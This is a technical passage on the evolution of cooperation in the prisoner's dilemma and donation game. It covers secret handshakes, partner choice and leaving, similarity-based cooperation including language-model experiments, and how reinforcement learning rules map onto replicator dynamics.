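A new signal avoids this problem at first, because no defector gives it yet. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described mutants that use such a signal as a secret handshake. They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against everybody else. In the running example, they get 2 from each other and 0 from ordinary defectors, which is also what defectors get from each other. A single mutant does as well as the defectors, and two or more do better, even if everyone meets at random, because the mutants cooperate only with each other.

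Then a faker appears, a mutant that gives the signal but defects. It gets 3 against a handshaker, where another handshaker would get 2, and 0 against another faker, where a handshaker would lose 1. Fakers therefore always outscore handshakers, and the population returns to defection. Another new signal could start the process again. The handshake can thus start cooperation when cooperators are extremely rare, but it can't sustain cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

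The genetic version is called a green beard, a name that Richard Dawkins popularised. It is a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. Carriers of a gene that produced only the mark would receive help without giving any. Known green beards are mostly in microorganisms, where a single molecule can sometimes serve as both the mark and the means of cooperating. For example, cells with a surface protein that sticks to copies of itself clump together, leaving out cells without the protein. A sign that players can display without giving anything up is easier to fake. Players who can choose or leave their partners can instead judge them by what they have done.

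### Matching trained agents

A designer can put cooperative programs together, but this may do little for programs that learn. When rb > c, cooperators earn more on average than defectors, but a defector would not necessarily gain by starting to cooperate. Suppose r is 0.4 and a defector tries cooperating for one round. Its partner has already been chosen, so it loses 1, just as it would with random partners. Cooperators earn more because of the partners they get. Agents that copy more successful players respond to that difference, but an agent that learns only from the immediate results of its own actions does not. For such a learner to benefit, cooperating now has to bring it better partners later, and its learning method has to credit the earlier action for them.

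Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) report results consistent with this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They trained 50 agents, five at a time, in two simulated worlds. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean up waste, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents strip an area, and not at all once it is bare. Agents learned by reinforcement within episodes of 1,000 steps. Over a longer period, the researchers also copied and varied agents according to how many apples they collected, minus any penalties.

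Wang and colleagues gave some agents a second small network that added an internal reward based on how all five players were doing. This network changed only through evolution, not through the agent's own learning, so it worked as an inherited motive. They then compared random groups with assortative matchmaking, which ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, they measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning.

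Matchmaking without the internal reward did no better than ordinary training, which ended with no reward in Cleanup. The internal reward with random groups also did no better in Cleanup, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents trained with both did very well. This is probably because, within an episode, cleaning still wasn't worthwhile for an agent that cared only about its own apples, whoever its partners were. An inherited motive could make cleaning rewarding at once, and matchmaking then let agents with that motive outscore the rest of the population.

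Rarity would still be an obstacle, because if one agent in 50 cleaned, the matchmaker would rank it first and group it with four agents that hardly cleaned. The method also relied on a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which Wang and colleagues point out is not normally available in such settings. They instead gave all five players in an episode the same internal-reward network and selected these networks by the group's total reward. This worked equally well with random groups. Each network then met only copies of itself, so r was 1 for the inherited motive even though the players' policies differed.

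### Cooperating with similar agents

A designer can tell agents how similar they are instead of grouping similar ones together. Oesterheld and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), studied a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent sees only one number, the difference between its own policy and its partner's plus some noise. In their simplest case, each policy is a cut-off, and the agent cooperates if the number it sees is no larger than its cut-off. That number is the gap between the two cut-offs plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

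With both cut-offs at 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers its cut-off to 0.9. It now cooperates 80% of the time, because its standard is stricter and its partner also looks less similar. The partner notices the difference too, and cooperates 90% of the time. At b = 3 and c = 1, the first agent saves 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because its partner does the same, so its payoff falls by 0.1. The partner's cooperation falls half as much as the agent's own. This ratio plays the role of r, and half of b is more than c. Here, unlike under matchmaking, becoming less cooperative directly lowers an agent's own payoff, so a learner can discover that it shouldn't do it.

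Getting agents to cooperate with similar partners in the first place is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks by alternately improving each one against the other, in a version of the game where cooperating was a complicated task. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. All 26 runs that started from random networks failed to establish cooperation, and their average score was −5.26. An agent has no reason to cooperate with similar partners if its partner doesn't reward similarity, so neither agent starts cooperating.

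They then pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. After this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average score was −2.77. The agents cooperated almost fully at first, then unlearned some of that cooperation while training against each other. The experiment shows that similarity can sustain some cooperation among learners. Each run had only two agents, both pretrained the same way, so it did not test whether a rare agent of this kind could spread among defectors.

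Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the same idea on nine language models. In their theory, an agent considering a switch from cooperation to defection treats the similarity score as the chance that its partner would switch too. Switching saves c but risks losing b, so the agent keeps cooperating if the score times b is larger than c, which again has the form rb > c. This reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice need not cause the other's.

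The models made single choices after seeing a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and did not learn during the test. Without any mention of similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, and stopped cooperating above that.

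Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, which was either answers to moral dilemmas or science questions, or just random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku cooperated even on the basis of random scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated random scores as noise, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when a random score was 100%. A defector that could get such a score could exploit these models as a faker exploits handshakers.

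The models were also poor judges of similarity. After reading one another's answers and explanations for very hard exam questions, they gave one another high similarity scores even though their answers often disagreed. They achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating when they relied on those scores, and about 2% when the scores were based on how often their answers actually agreed.

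## Partner choice and the option to leave

Partner choice means selecting, refusing or leaving partners because of how they behave. It differs from partner control, which means rewarding or punishing the partner you already have. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector can defect in return, which is a form of partner control, but has to stay until the partnership ends by chance. An out-for-tat player cooperates with everyone and leaves anyone who defects, which is partner choice without partner control.

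Players can choose partners by reputation, refuse an offer, or leave after a bad round. Reputation lets them judge a partner before playing. It can also make helping worthwhile when the recipient gives nothing back, because, as *Why humans might help strangers* points out, others may then choose the helper for a mutually beneficial partnership. Refusing only makes sense if there is an alternative. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, note that organisms may reject a trade if another partner offers a better deal. Leaving requires the least information, only what the current partner just did, but a cooperator loses c to each defector before finding out. Two cooperators among thousands of defectors could find each other quickly by reputation if somebody reported their behaviour reliably, but if they could only leave, they would have to play the defectors one by one.

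### How leaving sorts players who meet at random

Suppose there are 120 cooperators and 120 defectors, and all of them stay with a partner who cooperated and leave one who defected. Two cooperators then stay together, and every other pair splits up. Players without a partner go into a pool, where they pair up at random for the next round. If no pair ends for any other reason, the average results at b = 3 and c = 1 are:

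| Round | Cooperators in the pool | Defectors in the pool | Cooperators with a cooperating partner | Defectors with a cooperating partner | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 60 (50%) | 60 (50%) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 80 (67%) | 40 (33%) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 90 (75%) | 30 (25%) | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In the first round, half of the cooperators meet each other by chance and stay out of the pool from then on. The other 60 return to it with all 120 defectors, so cooperators are now a third of the pool. Twenty of them meet each other in the second round, and ten more in the third. Assortment (r) rises from 0 in the first round to 1/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Cooperators earn as much as defectors in the second round and more in the third, as the condition rb > c predicts. Assortment rises even though players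 can't recognise a cooperator in advance and the pool always pairs them at random.

This sorting is much slower when cooperators are rare. If only 12 of the 240 players cooperate, r is about 9% in the third round, and cooperators are still losing 0.59 per round on average. Over time, more cooperators would find each other, but some of their partnerships would also end for outside reasons. If a tenth of the remaining pairs break up by chance each round, as at w = 0.9, r settles at 24% when 5% of players cooperate, which is too low for cooperation to spread.

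### Cooperators and defectors side by side

In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) analysed the case in which everyone leaves defectors. They found that cooperators and defectors can coexist stably if the chance that a cooperating pair breaks up after a round is below (b − c)²/(b + c)². At b = 3 and c = 1 this is 1/4, so cooperating pairs must last more than four rounds on average. If they don't, cooperation dies out however common it is at the start.

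When a tenth of cooperating pairs break up each round, cooperators gain ground once they make up 9.2% of the population and stop gaining at 90.8%. They can't take over completely, because a lone defector among cooperators would find a new partner to exploit every round and get 3, while the cooperators got 2. At 90.8%, most cooperators are in lasting pairs, and the pool of players without partners is only 61% cooperators. Defectors often meet other defectors there, and both types average 1.82 per round.

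When defectors also leave each other, they keep crowding the pool of unmatched players, so out-for-tat needs a larger share to start spreading than the 5.6% that tit-for-tat needs with fixed partners. If always-defect players never leave anyone, the payoff formula in *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of 0.8%. Two defectors who meet then stay together for ten rounds on average, while an out-for-tat player who meets a defector returns to the pool immediately. Out-for-tat players who are 0.8% of the population therefore make up nearly 5% of the pool.

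This low threshold may not last. A defector that left other defectors to look for cooperators would average about 0.15 per round in that population, roughly ten times as much as anyone else. As such defectors spread, they would fill the pool and push the threshold up towards 9.2%. Whether leaving helps rare cooperators therefore depends on whether the defectors around them stay with one another or leave.

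Zhang and colleagues also ran the game with 264 students. The payoffs were equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, and a computer ended each partnership with probability 1/6 after every round. The option to leave reduced cooperation from 72% of the time to 56%. When everyone got a new partner every round, students cooperated 32% of the time. But more than half of moves were cooperative from the start in both versions with lasting partnerships, so the experiment did not test whether the option to leave helps cooperation get started. After a partner defected, students chose to stay 53% of the time. They left less readily than in the model, which may be why they cooperated less than the model's prediction of 82%.

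### When the leaving rule evolves too

In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) let the rules for leaving evolve along with cooperation. Each player inherits three choices: whether to cooperate, whether to stay after a partner cooperates, and whether to stay after a partner defects. These combine into eight strategies, none of which allows retaliation by defecting. They simulated 400 players, adding 1 to each payoff in the running example. Players died at random, and each newcomer copied the strategy of a player chosen with probability proportional to that player's latest payoff, with a 5% chance of mutating to a random strategy instead.

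Players almost never cooperated when they lived for fewer than eight rounds on average. When they lived for more than 30, the population came to cooperate substantially, even if it started with only defectors. At 20 rounds, it could switch between low and high cooperation. A partnership ends when either partner dies, so lifetimes of 8 and 30 rounds allow partnerships of about 4 and 15 rounds on average. The 4-round average is close to the minimum of four that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for the same b and c.

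The two most common strategies in the cooperative populations were out-for-tat and its defecting counterpart, which stays with cooperators and leaves defectors. One run began with unconditional cooperators who never left a partner. Defectors soon exploited these cooperators, who began to die out. The defectors then had fewer easy victims, and out-for-tat players, who lost only one round to each defector, took over much of the population.

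Mutation probably matters a great deal to these results. It turns about one newcomer in 40 into a cooperator, so new cooperators keep appearing. In Zhang and colleagues' model, which has no mutation, a small enough group of cooperators can never spread in a population of defectors, however long partnerships last.

### Escaping retaliation, and trial periods

Leaving also weakens partner control, because a tit-for-tat player can't retaliate against someone who has left. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain that if players can leave and new partners know nothing about their past, a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round can't be in equilibrium. This is because a mutant could defect, leave for a new partner, and get b every round.

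One solution is to begin each partnership with a trial period. In the simplest version, a player defects in the first round, stays if the partner stays, and then cooperates, leaving if the partner later defects. At b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, two such players get nothing in the first round and 2 in every later one, for an average of 1.8. A defector that stays through the trial and then defects gets at most 3 every two rounds, and because some partnerships end by chance during the trial, it averages 1.42, less than the 1.8 it would get by cooperating after the trial.

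The working-paper version of the study shows how long the trial has to be. If it lasts T rounds, cooperation afterwards is an equilibrium when

b/c ≥ (1 − w^(T+1)) / (w − w^(T+1)).

With T = 0 the right side is infinite, so there is no equilibrium without a trial. With T = 1 the right side equals 1 + 1/w. At b = 3 and c = 1, a one-round trial is therefore enough if w is at least 0.5, while at w = 0.4 two rounds are needed.

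A trial costs cooperators some of the benefit of cooperating, but it costs them nothing among defectors, since everyone gets 0 in the first round anyway. This can make a big difference to a rare strategy. Here are the population shares that different strategies need in order to outscore defectors at w = 0.9:

| Cooperative strategy | Defectors stay with each other | Defectors leave each other |
|---|---|---|
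| Tit-for-tat, with no option to leave | 5.6% | – |
| Out-for-tat | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| One-round trial, then cooperate or leave | 1.2% | no minimum |

There is no minimum in the last case because defectors who leave after the first round are gone before the trial player cooperates, so they can't exploit it. Two trial players who meet both stay and then cooperate. Staying is a signal like the secret handshake, but it still works when defectors fake it, because a defector who stays through the trial gains only once and then has to start again with a new partner.

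Graser and colleagues show that the option to leave gives populations another route out of defection. When everybody defects, leaving after every round doesn't change a defector's payoff, so defectors who always leave can spread by drift. Once they take over, trial players can invade at any value of w. The older route, through suspicious tit-for-tat, works only if w is high enough.

Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with and without the option to leave to measure its overall effect. Strategies were finite automata, as in García and van Veelen's earlier work, and in one set of runs leaving could be the action in any state except the first. Mutations occurred on average once every 250 births. The simulations covered benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and values of w from 0.01 to 0.95. Averaged over this range, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, and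 it was not lower at any combination of values. The 42% figure depends on the range, as Graser and colleagues point out, and would be smaller if they had included higher ratios.

The increase came partly from populations escaping universal defection sooner and partly from assortment, which can make cooperation harder to dislodge. Some trial players leave defectors, while others stay and defect for ever. Retaliation works better against a single defector, holding the defector's average payoff to 0.27 per round instead of 1.42, because leaving lets it exploit someone else. But once there are more defectors, those that cooperators have left mostly meet each other in the pool. Graser and colleagues prove that, in a direct contest between the two kinds of trial player, the retaliators do better only when defectors are already beating both.

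These simulations and the student experiment don't really conflict, because the students began with plenty of cooperation and played for about an hour at most, while the simulated populations lost and regained cooperation many times. An option that slightly weakens cooperation once it is common can still raise the long-run average if it shortens the periods without cooperation.

### Mistakes and small cliques

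In Graser and colleagues' model, players never make mistakes. Mistakes would hurt out-for-tat players badly, because one accidental defection sends two cooperators back to the pool. If each player does the opposite of what it intends 5% of the time, a partnership that would have lasted ten rounds lasts about five.

Hruschka and Henrich (2006), in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, simulated players who could be more patient. Each player remembered up to three partners and kept a single rating for each. After every round together, the new rating was

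d × old rating + (1 − d) × (payoff from the round / highest possible payoff),

where d is the weight of the past. Players tried to meet the partners they rated highest, and only those who failed went into the random pool. They forgot partners whose rating fell below a set minimum.

The most successful strategy was the cliquer, as Hruschka and Henrich call it. It cooperates with the partners it remembers, and with strangers only while it has room for more partners. A typical cliquer had d = 0.5 and a minimum rating of 0.15. When the benefit is twice the cost, its rating of a partner is 0.33 after one round of mutual cooperation and approaches 0.67 if both keep cooperating. Once the rating is near 0.67, three defections in a row end the partnership. Early on, two are enough, and a stranger who defects at the first meeting never becomes a partner.

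Hruschka and Henrich then put a few cliquers into a population of 400 with no further mutation. Groups of eight, or 2%, consistently invaded and replaced the defectors, even when 5% of moves were mistakes and 5% of attempts to meet a preferred partner failed. Without either kind of error, out-for-tat could invade from 1%. When players sometimes failed to meet a preferred partner but made no mistaken moves, out-for-tat settled at about half of the population, but it died out when 5% of moves were mistakes.

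Cliquers do well partly because defectors gain little from them. Once a cliquer has three good partners, it defects against everyone else, so a roaming defector finds few agents to exploit. A trial period has a similar effect. Cliquers also competed well with part-time defectors, who cooperated enough to keep some partners but defected at random. As long as cooperation created any net benefit, cliquers made up between 86% and 97% of the population.

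### Choosiness and cooperation rising together

*The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008) lets cooperation vary by degrees, whereas so far it has been all or nothing. Each player inherits a level of cooperativeness and a level of choosiness, which is the lowest cooperativeness it will accept from a partner. After each round, a player leaves a partner who falls below that level and gets a new one at random. Neither trait changes in response to how a partner behaves, so again there is no partner control.

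Cooperation can spread in a population that starts out almost wholly uncooperative, as long as its members differ a little in how cooperative they are. A choosy player then gains by leaving a below-average partner, if enough time remains to benefit from a better one. As choosiness spreads, the least cooperative players lose partners more often. According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, players whose partners keep leaving them lose more payoff than those who stay together. Slightly more cooperative players therefore do better, and average cooperation rises. With better partners available, players benefit from being even choosier. McNamara and colleagues describe the result as competition to be more generous than others.

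Each step in this process needs only partners who are slightly more cooperative than average, so no fully cooperative mutant has to survive among defectors. But the process does need players to vary. If everyone is equally likely to cooperate, a player loses by searching for a better partner and gains nothing, so choosiness should decline. This can also happen once cooperation has spread, unless mutation or something else keeps producing less cooperative players. Variation also matters when agents learn by policy gradient, as in Russell and colleagues' model.

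### When searching is worth it

All of these models depend on there being better partners, and some make them easy to find. In Graser and colleagues' model, for instance, a player who leaves always has a new partner by the next round. Izquierdo and colleagues found that delays in finding partners did not change their conclusions, but partners can be scarce in other ways.

Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 agents who moved freely between patches of resources and worked with whoever was there. Agents could see how cooperative the others on a patch had been and choose a patch accordingly. When two was the ideal number per patch, agents evolved to cooperate beyond their own immediate interest only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to work in a pair. With fewer patches, the agents crowded together, and attracting another partner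 did more harm than good. When patches suited three or more agents, extra cooperation did not evolve even when patches were plentiful. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that a single member makes little difference to the average quality of a larger group, so it gains little by trying to attract others. They suggest that scarce opportunities are why nobody has found evidence of partner choice in some natural settings, such as the group hunts of carnivores.

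In the donation game, an out-for-tat player's main difficulty is finding another cooperator. At w = 0.9, it loses 1 to each defector it tries and gains 20 from a partnership with a cooperator. If 1% of the pool cooperates, it meets 99 defectors on average before it finds a cooperator, so it loses 99 to gain 20. To break even, it needs at least one player in 21 (4.8%) to cooperate. If partnerships last four rounds instead of ten, finding a cooperator is worth only 8, and the threshold rises to one in nine. Yam's account of McNamara and colleagues' model includes the same condition, with cooperation and choosiness rising together when players live for many rounds.

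Search costs make it even harder for rare cooperators to spread, but they can protect cooperation that already exists. Suppose each player pays a fee for every new partnership. A defector who leaves after each round pays it every round, while a cooperator who stays with the same partner for ten rounds pays it once. At b = 3 and c = 1, a fee above 1.11 makes defecting and leaving less profitable than staying and cooperating, so no trial period is necessary. With the same fee, however, searching is worthwhile only once cooperators make up about 10% of the pool, compared with 4.8% without it.

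## What inheritance and random mutation correspond to in training

Most of the results so far come from fixed-trait models. To apply them to trained agents, you need an argument with three premises:

1. Behaviour lasts long enough to earn its payoff.
2. Behaviour that earns more becomes more common.
3. New behaviour arises rarely and at random.

In biology, inheritance, selection and mutation make all three roughly true. In training, whether they hold depends on the method. Two methods matter here besides copying, Q-learning and policy gradient. An evolution strategy keeps one set of parameters, scores random variants of the whole set, and moves the parameters towards the variants that scored best. Under selection among whole models, a developer keeps several models, discards those that score worst and replaces them with altered copies of the best.

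| Method | What lasts | What becomes more common if it pays | Where new behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying other agents | An agent's whole strategy, until it copies someone | Strategies, among agents | Random mutants |
| Q-learning | Estimates of each action's value, partly overwritten after every round | The action with the highest estimate, inside one agent | Exploratory moves |
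| Policy gradient | The policy, until the next update | Actions that came before high rewards, inside one agent | Moves drawn at random from the agent's own policy |
| Evolution strategy | Each variant, while it earns its score | Changes to the parameters | Random variants of the parameters |
| Selection among whole models | Each model, if it doesn't train further | Models, in the collection | Altered copies, and any training between selections |

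Copying satisfies all three premises more or less by construction, and selection among models comes close if the models don't train between rounds of selection. Each of the other methods violates at least one premise.

### How long behaviour lasts

A tit-for-tat player needs several rounds with another tit-for-tat player to collect most of its 20 points. It gets them in a copying model because its strategy doesn't change while it plays. Evolution strategies also keep each variant fixed until they have scored it. A policy-gradient agent usually keeps its policy for a whole episode, so it can credit an early cooperative move with later rewards if the episode is long enough to include them.

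Q-learning updates after every round, and its learning rate determines how quickly past rewards lose weight. After ten more updates to the same estimate, a reward keeps 35% of its original weight at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 0.1% at 0.5. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which two Q-learners played a donation game where the benefit was six times the cost, and each explored 1% of the time. They cooperated most when they learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Slow learners that ignored future rewards cooperated less, and agents that quickly overwrote their experience ended up defecting.

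A payoff is also a poor guide if the agent's partners have changed since it earned that payoff. In the copying model of Glynatsi and colleagues, one player in a hundred revises its strategy at a time, so a strategy's next partners are much like its last ones. When every agent learns, they can all change at once. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes each learner as pursuing a moving target. A lone Q-learner in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best policy if it tries every action often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate, but it loses that guarantee when other agents are learning too.

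### Competition between actions inside one agent

The second premise has the most mathematical support. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple learning rule, Cross learning, is formally related to the replicator equation. Cross learning uses rewards between 0 and 1. If an action brings a reward of 0.2, the agent moves its probability of taking that action a fifth of the way towards 1.

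Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x, and let R and S be its average rewards after cooperating and after defecting. It cooperates with probability x and then raises x by R(1 − x). It defects with probability 1 − x and then lowers x by Sx. The average change is therefore

x × R(1 − x) − (1 − x) × Sx = x(1 − x)(R − S),

which is the replicator equation for two types with payoffs R and S. In the one-round donation game, the payoffs fit the 0-to-1 range if you add 1 and divide by 4. Defecting still earns more, so x falls, just as the share of cooperators does in a population. If the steps are small enough, an individual learner stays close to this average path for a long time.

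Karl Tuyls and colleagues later extended the link to Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, includes their result among the formal correspondences between learning and evolution. For two actions, a learning rate α and a temperature T, it reads

dx/dt = α × x(1 − x) × [(R − S)/T − ln(x/(1 − x))].

The first term in the bracket is selection. The second pulls x towards 50%, much as mutation does in a population. In the one-round donation game, R − S is −1, and the two terms cancel when x = 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). The agent still cooperates 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1/3. It cooperates only because it explores, so a steady 5% of cooperative moves is not evidence that cooperation is spreading. The formula assumes that the agent updates both estimates equally fast, but ordinary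 Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Bloembergen and colleagues list a variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, that corrects for this.

Policy gradient is further from the replicator equation. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary dynamics of soft-max policy gradient in multi-agent settings*, show that it behaves like the replicator equation for a different game. In that game, an action's payoff is

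(the agent's chance of taking the action) × (the action's real payoff − the agent's average payoff).

An action can therefore be excellent and still count for very little, if the agent hardly ever takes it.

In all three results, the competitors are the actions available to one agent. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) state explicitly in *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, an earlier version of the work, that each population in the evolutionary model corresponds to a single learning agent. If x rises from 5% to 50%, one agent cooperates more often, but the rise doesn't measure how many agents are cooperators.

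Some results for fixed traits still hold under this change of meaning. Suppose that, at the start of each game, every agent picks either tit-for-tat or always-defect for the whole game, and learns how often to pick each. If they all pick tit-for-tat with probability x, each agent meets a tit-for-tat partner with probability x, just as it would in a population where a share x always played tit-for-tat. At b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, picking tit-for-tat gains 17 compared with always-defect if the partner has also picked tit-for-tat, and loses 1 otherwise. The threshold is again 5.6%, even though no agent is permanently a tit-for-tat player. But this relies on agents choosing between complete strategies, and an agent that learns move by move has to build tit-for-tat from separate decisions.

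The assortment condition rb > c does not apply to learners in the same way, because it compares cooperators with defectors, while a learner compares its own actions. The takeover probabilities don't apply either, because they depend on which agents happen to be copied and replaced. Chance affects a learner through the moves and partners it samples.

The theory applies most directly when whole models compete. Garrido-Merchán describes a method in which researchers take a set of trained policies, estimate by simulation how well each does against the others, and analyse the resulting payoff table with the replicator equation. A pool of policies is evolutionarily stable if no single new policy can invade it. The payoff table is valid only while the models do not change. If they keep training between selections, a copy may inherit mainly a way of learning rather than a fixed behaviour.

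### Why a rare action is slow to learn

Even where learning and copying favour the same action, they can differ greatly in speed. The rate of change is proportional to x(1 − x) in the replicator equation and to [x(1 − x)]² in plain policy gradient.

The square arises because a softmax policy stores a preference number for each action rather than a probability, and the gaps between these numbers determine the probabilities. According to the derivation in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy-gradient step for a preference number has the same form as the replicator equation. For two actions, it is x(1 − x) times the difference in reward. Converting that step into a change in probability introduces a second factor of x(1 − x). Widening the gap by 0.1 in favour of cooperation raises x by about 2.5 percentage points when x is 50%, but only about 0.1 points when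 x is 1%.

For the same difference in reward, learning slows down as follows, relative to its speed at 50%:

| Chance of cooperating | Replicator equation | Plain softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.8 times slower | 7.7 times slower |
| 5% | 5 times slower | 28 times slower |
| 1% | 25 times slower | 640 times slower |

Suppose cooperating has begun to pay, and always earns the same amount more than defecting. Under the replicator equation, getting to 50% takes about twice as long from 1% as from 10%. Under policy gradient, it takes about eight times as long. Agents that have spent a long time learning to defect may therefore barely respond when their partners start to reciprocate. The slowness also works the other way, since policy gradient takes a long time to get rid of the last traces of cooperation. (These are average speeds. A few lucky rewards can move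 an individual agent faster.)

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Parmas, Duéñez-Guzmán, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) showed that softmax policy gradient can perform poorly even when its environment changes only mildly. The paper proposed a gradient method that skips one of the two steps that produce the square, and whose average behaviour matches the replicator equation. With this method, learning an action is only 25 times slower when the agent chooses it 1% of the time than when it chooses it 50% of the time.

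With three or more actions, policy gradient can also break the second premise outright for a while. Suppose an agent picks a complete strategy for each game, and 20% of its partners play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. At w = 0.9, the strategies do as follows:

| Strategy | Average payoff | How often the agent picks it | Its share at first, under the replicator equation | Its share at first, under policy gradient |
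|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.2 | 1% | Rises | Falls |
| Always-defect | 0.6 | 79% | Rises | Rises |
| Always-cooperate | −4 | 20% | Falls | Falls |

Tit-for-tat is easily the best choice, but the agent picks it so seldom that it has almost no effect on learning. The agent mainly learns to replace always-cooperate with always-defect, which makes it less likely to pick tit-for-tat as well. Tit-for-tat starts to recover only once always-cooperate has become even rarer. The agent's average payoff rises throughout, so a graph of its rewards would show no sign of a problem.

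Bernasconi and colleagues call starting points like this bad initialisations. If the partners don't change, the agent always reaches the best action eventually, but it may first move towards worse ones. The problem can't occur with only two actions, or if the agent starts by picking every action equally often. But it does occur when the best strategy is rare and a mediocre one is common, which is the kind of case that matters for invasion.

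### One shared parameter, two opposite lessons

Researchers often run many agents as copies of one program, because training one program takes less computation than training many. What these agents learn can depend entirely on how training assigns credit.

Suppose a program has one adjustable number, p, which is its chance of cooperating and starts at 5%. Copies of the program meet in pairs and play one round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each drawing its move independently.

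One way to train the program is to change p for every copy and measure the average payoff. Each copy pays c with probability p and receives b with probability p, so it earns

bp − cp = 2p

on average. Raising p from 5% to 6% raises the average payoff from 0.10 to 0.12. The slope is b − c, or +2, whatever p is, so training raises p until everyone cooperates.

Alternatively, training can credit each copy's action with the reward that this copy received. Write q for the partner's chance of cooperating. The copy earns

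bq − cp

on average, and since the partner's draw is independent, the calculation treats q as fixed. The slope with respect to p is −c, or −1. In the training data, copies that cooperated earned −0.85 on average and copies that defected earned 0.15, so training lowers p. But q is really the same number as p. When p falls, every copy's partners cooperate less as well, and the average payoff falls with it. Training ends with everyone defecting and earning 0, where the first method would have reached 2 each.

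A copy loses 1 by cooperating more and gains 3 because its partner also cooperates more, which gives the +2. The second method leaves out the gain of 3.

This difference doesn't come from using gradients rather than evolution. A policy gradient that credits each action with both players' rewards has a slope of +2, while an evolution strategy that tests one altered copy among unaltered ones has a slope of −1. If a share s of the altered copy's partners have the same alteration, the slope is sb − c. This is the assortment condition with s in place of r, so cooperation increases if more than a third of the partners have the alteration.

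Garrido-Merchán describes the same split in models of very large populations. In a mean-field game, each agent chooses its best response to the crowd's behavior, which it takes as given, while in mean-field control a planner chooses one policy for the whole crowd. In his example, drivers can take either of two roads. The first has a cost to each driver equal to the fraction of drivers who use it, and the second always has a cost of 1. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the first road, at a cost of 1 each. A planner would send half of them down each road, for an average cost of 0.75.

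In both versions of the shared-parameter case, all the copies always have the same p, so there is never a rare cooperator that could invade a population of defectors. If the copies end up cooperating, that is not evidence that a few cooperative agents could spread among independently trained ones.

### Exploration and initialisation in place of mutation

A mutation in a fixed-trait model is rare, but it produces a complete strategy, and the mutant keeps it. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned to defect still cooperates in 5% of rounds through exploration, far more often than mutants appear in most of the models above. But each exploratory move lasts only one round, and in the next the agent is as likely to defect as before. To find out what a tit-for-tat player earns from another one over ten rounds, the agent would have to cooperate ten times in a row, and the chance of doing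 so by exploration alone is about one in ten trillion.

A learning agent may not need to try the whole strategy at once. Suppose a Q-learner meets a tit-for-tat partner, can see the partner's last move and gives weight to future rewards. One exploratory act of cooperation lowers its payoff by 1, and the partner's cooperation in the next round gives it 3. The agent can learn from this that cooperating is worthwhile. Among defectors, it loses 1 and gets nothing back, so it learns nothing that would help cooperation start.

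An exploratory move can also turn a defector into a cooperator for a while. Suppose an ε-greedy agent ignores future rewards and estimates the value of cooperating at −1 and defecting at 0. It explores by cooperating in a round when its partner also cooperates, and gets 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.5, so it now prefers to cooperate and does so 95% of the time. If it then cooperates with a defector, the estimate drops to −0.25 and it goes back to defecting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same reward of 2 raises the estimate only to −0.7, so the agent still prefers to defect. A higher learning rate therefore makes agents more likely to switch to cooperating after a good outcome, and also more likely to switch back after a bad one.

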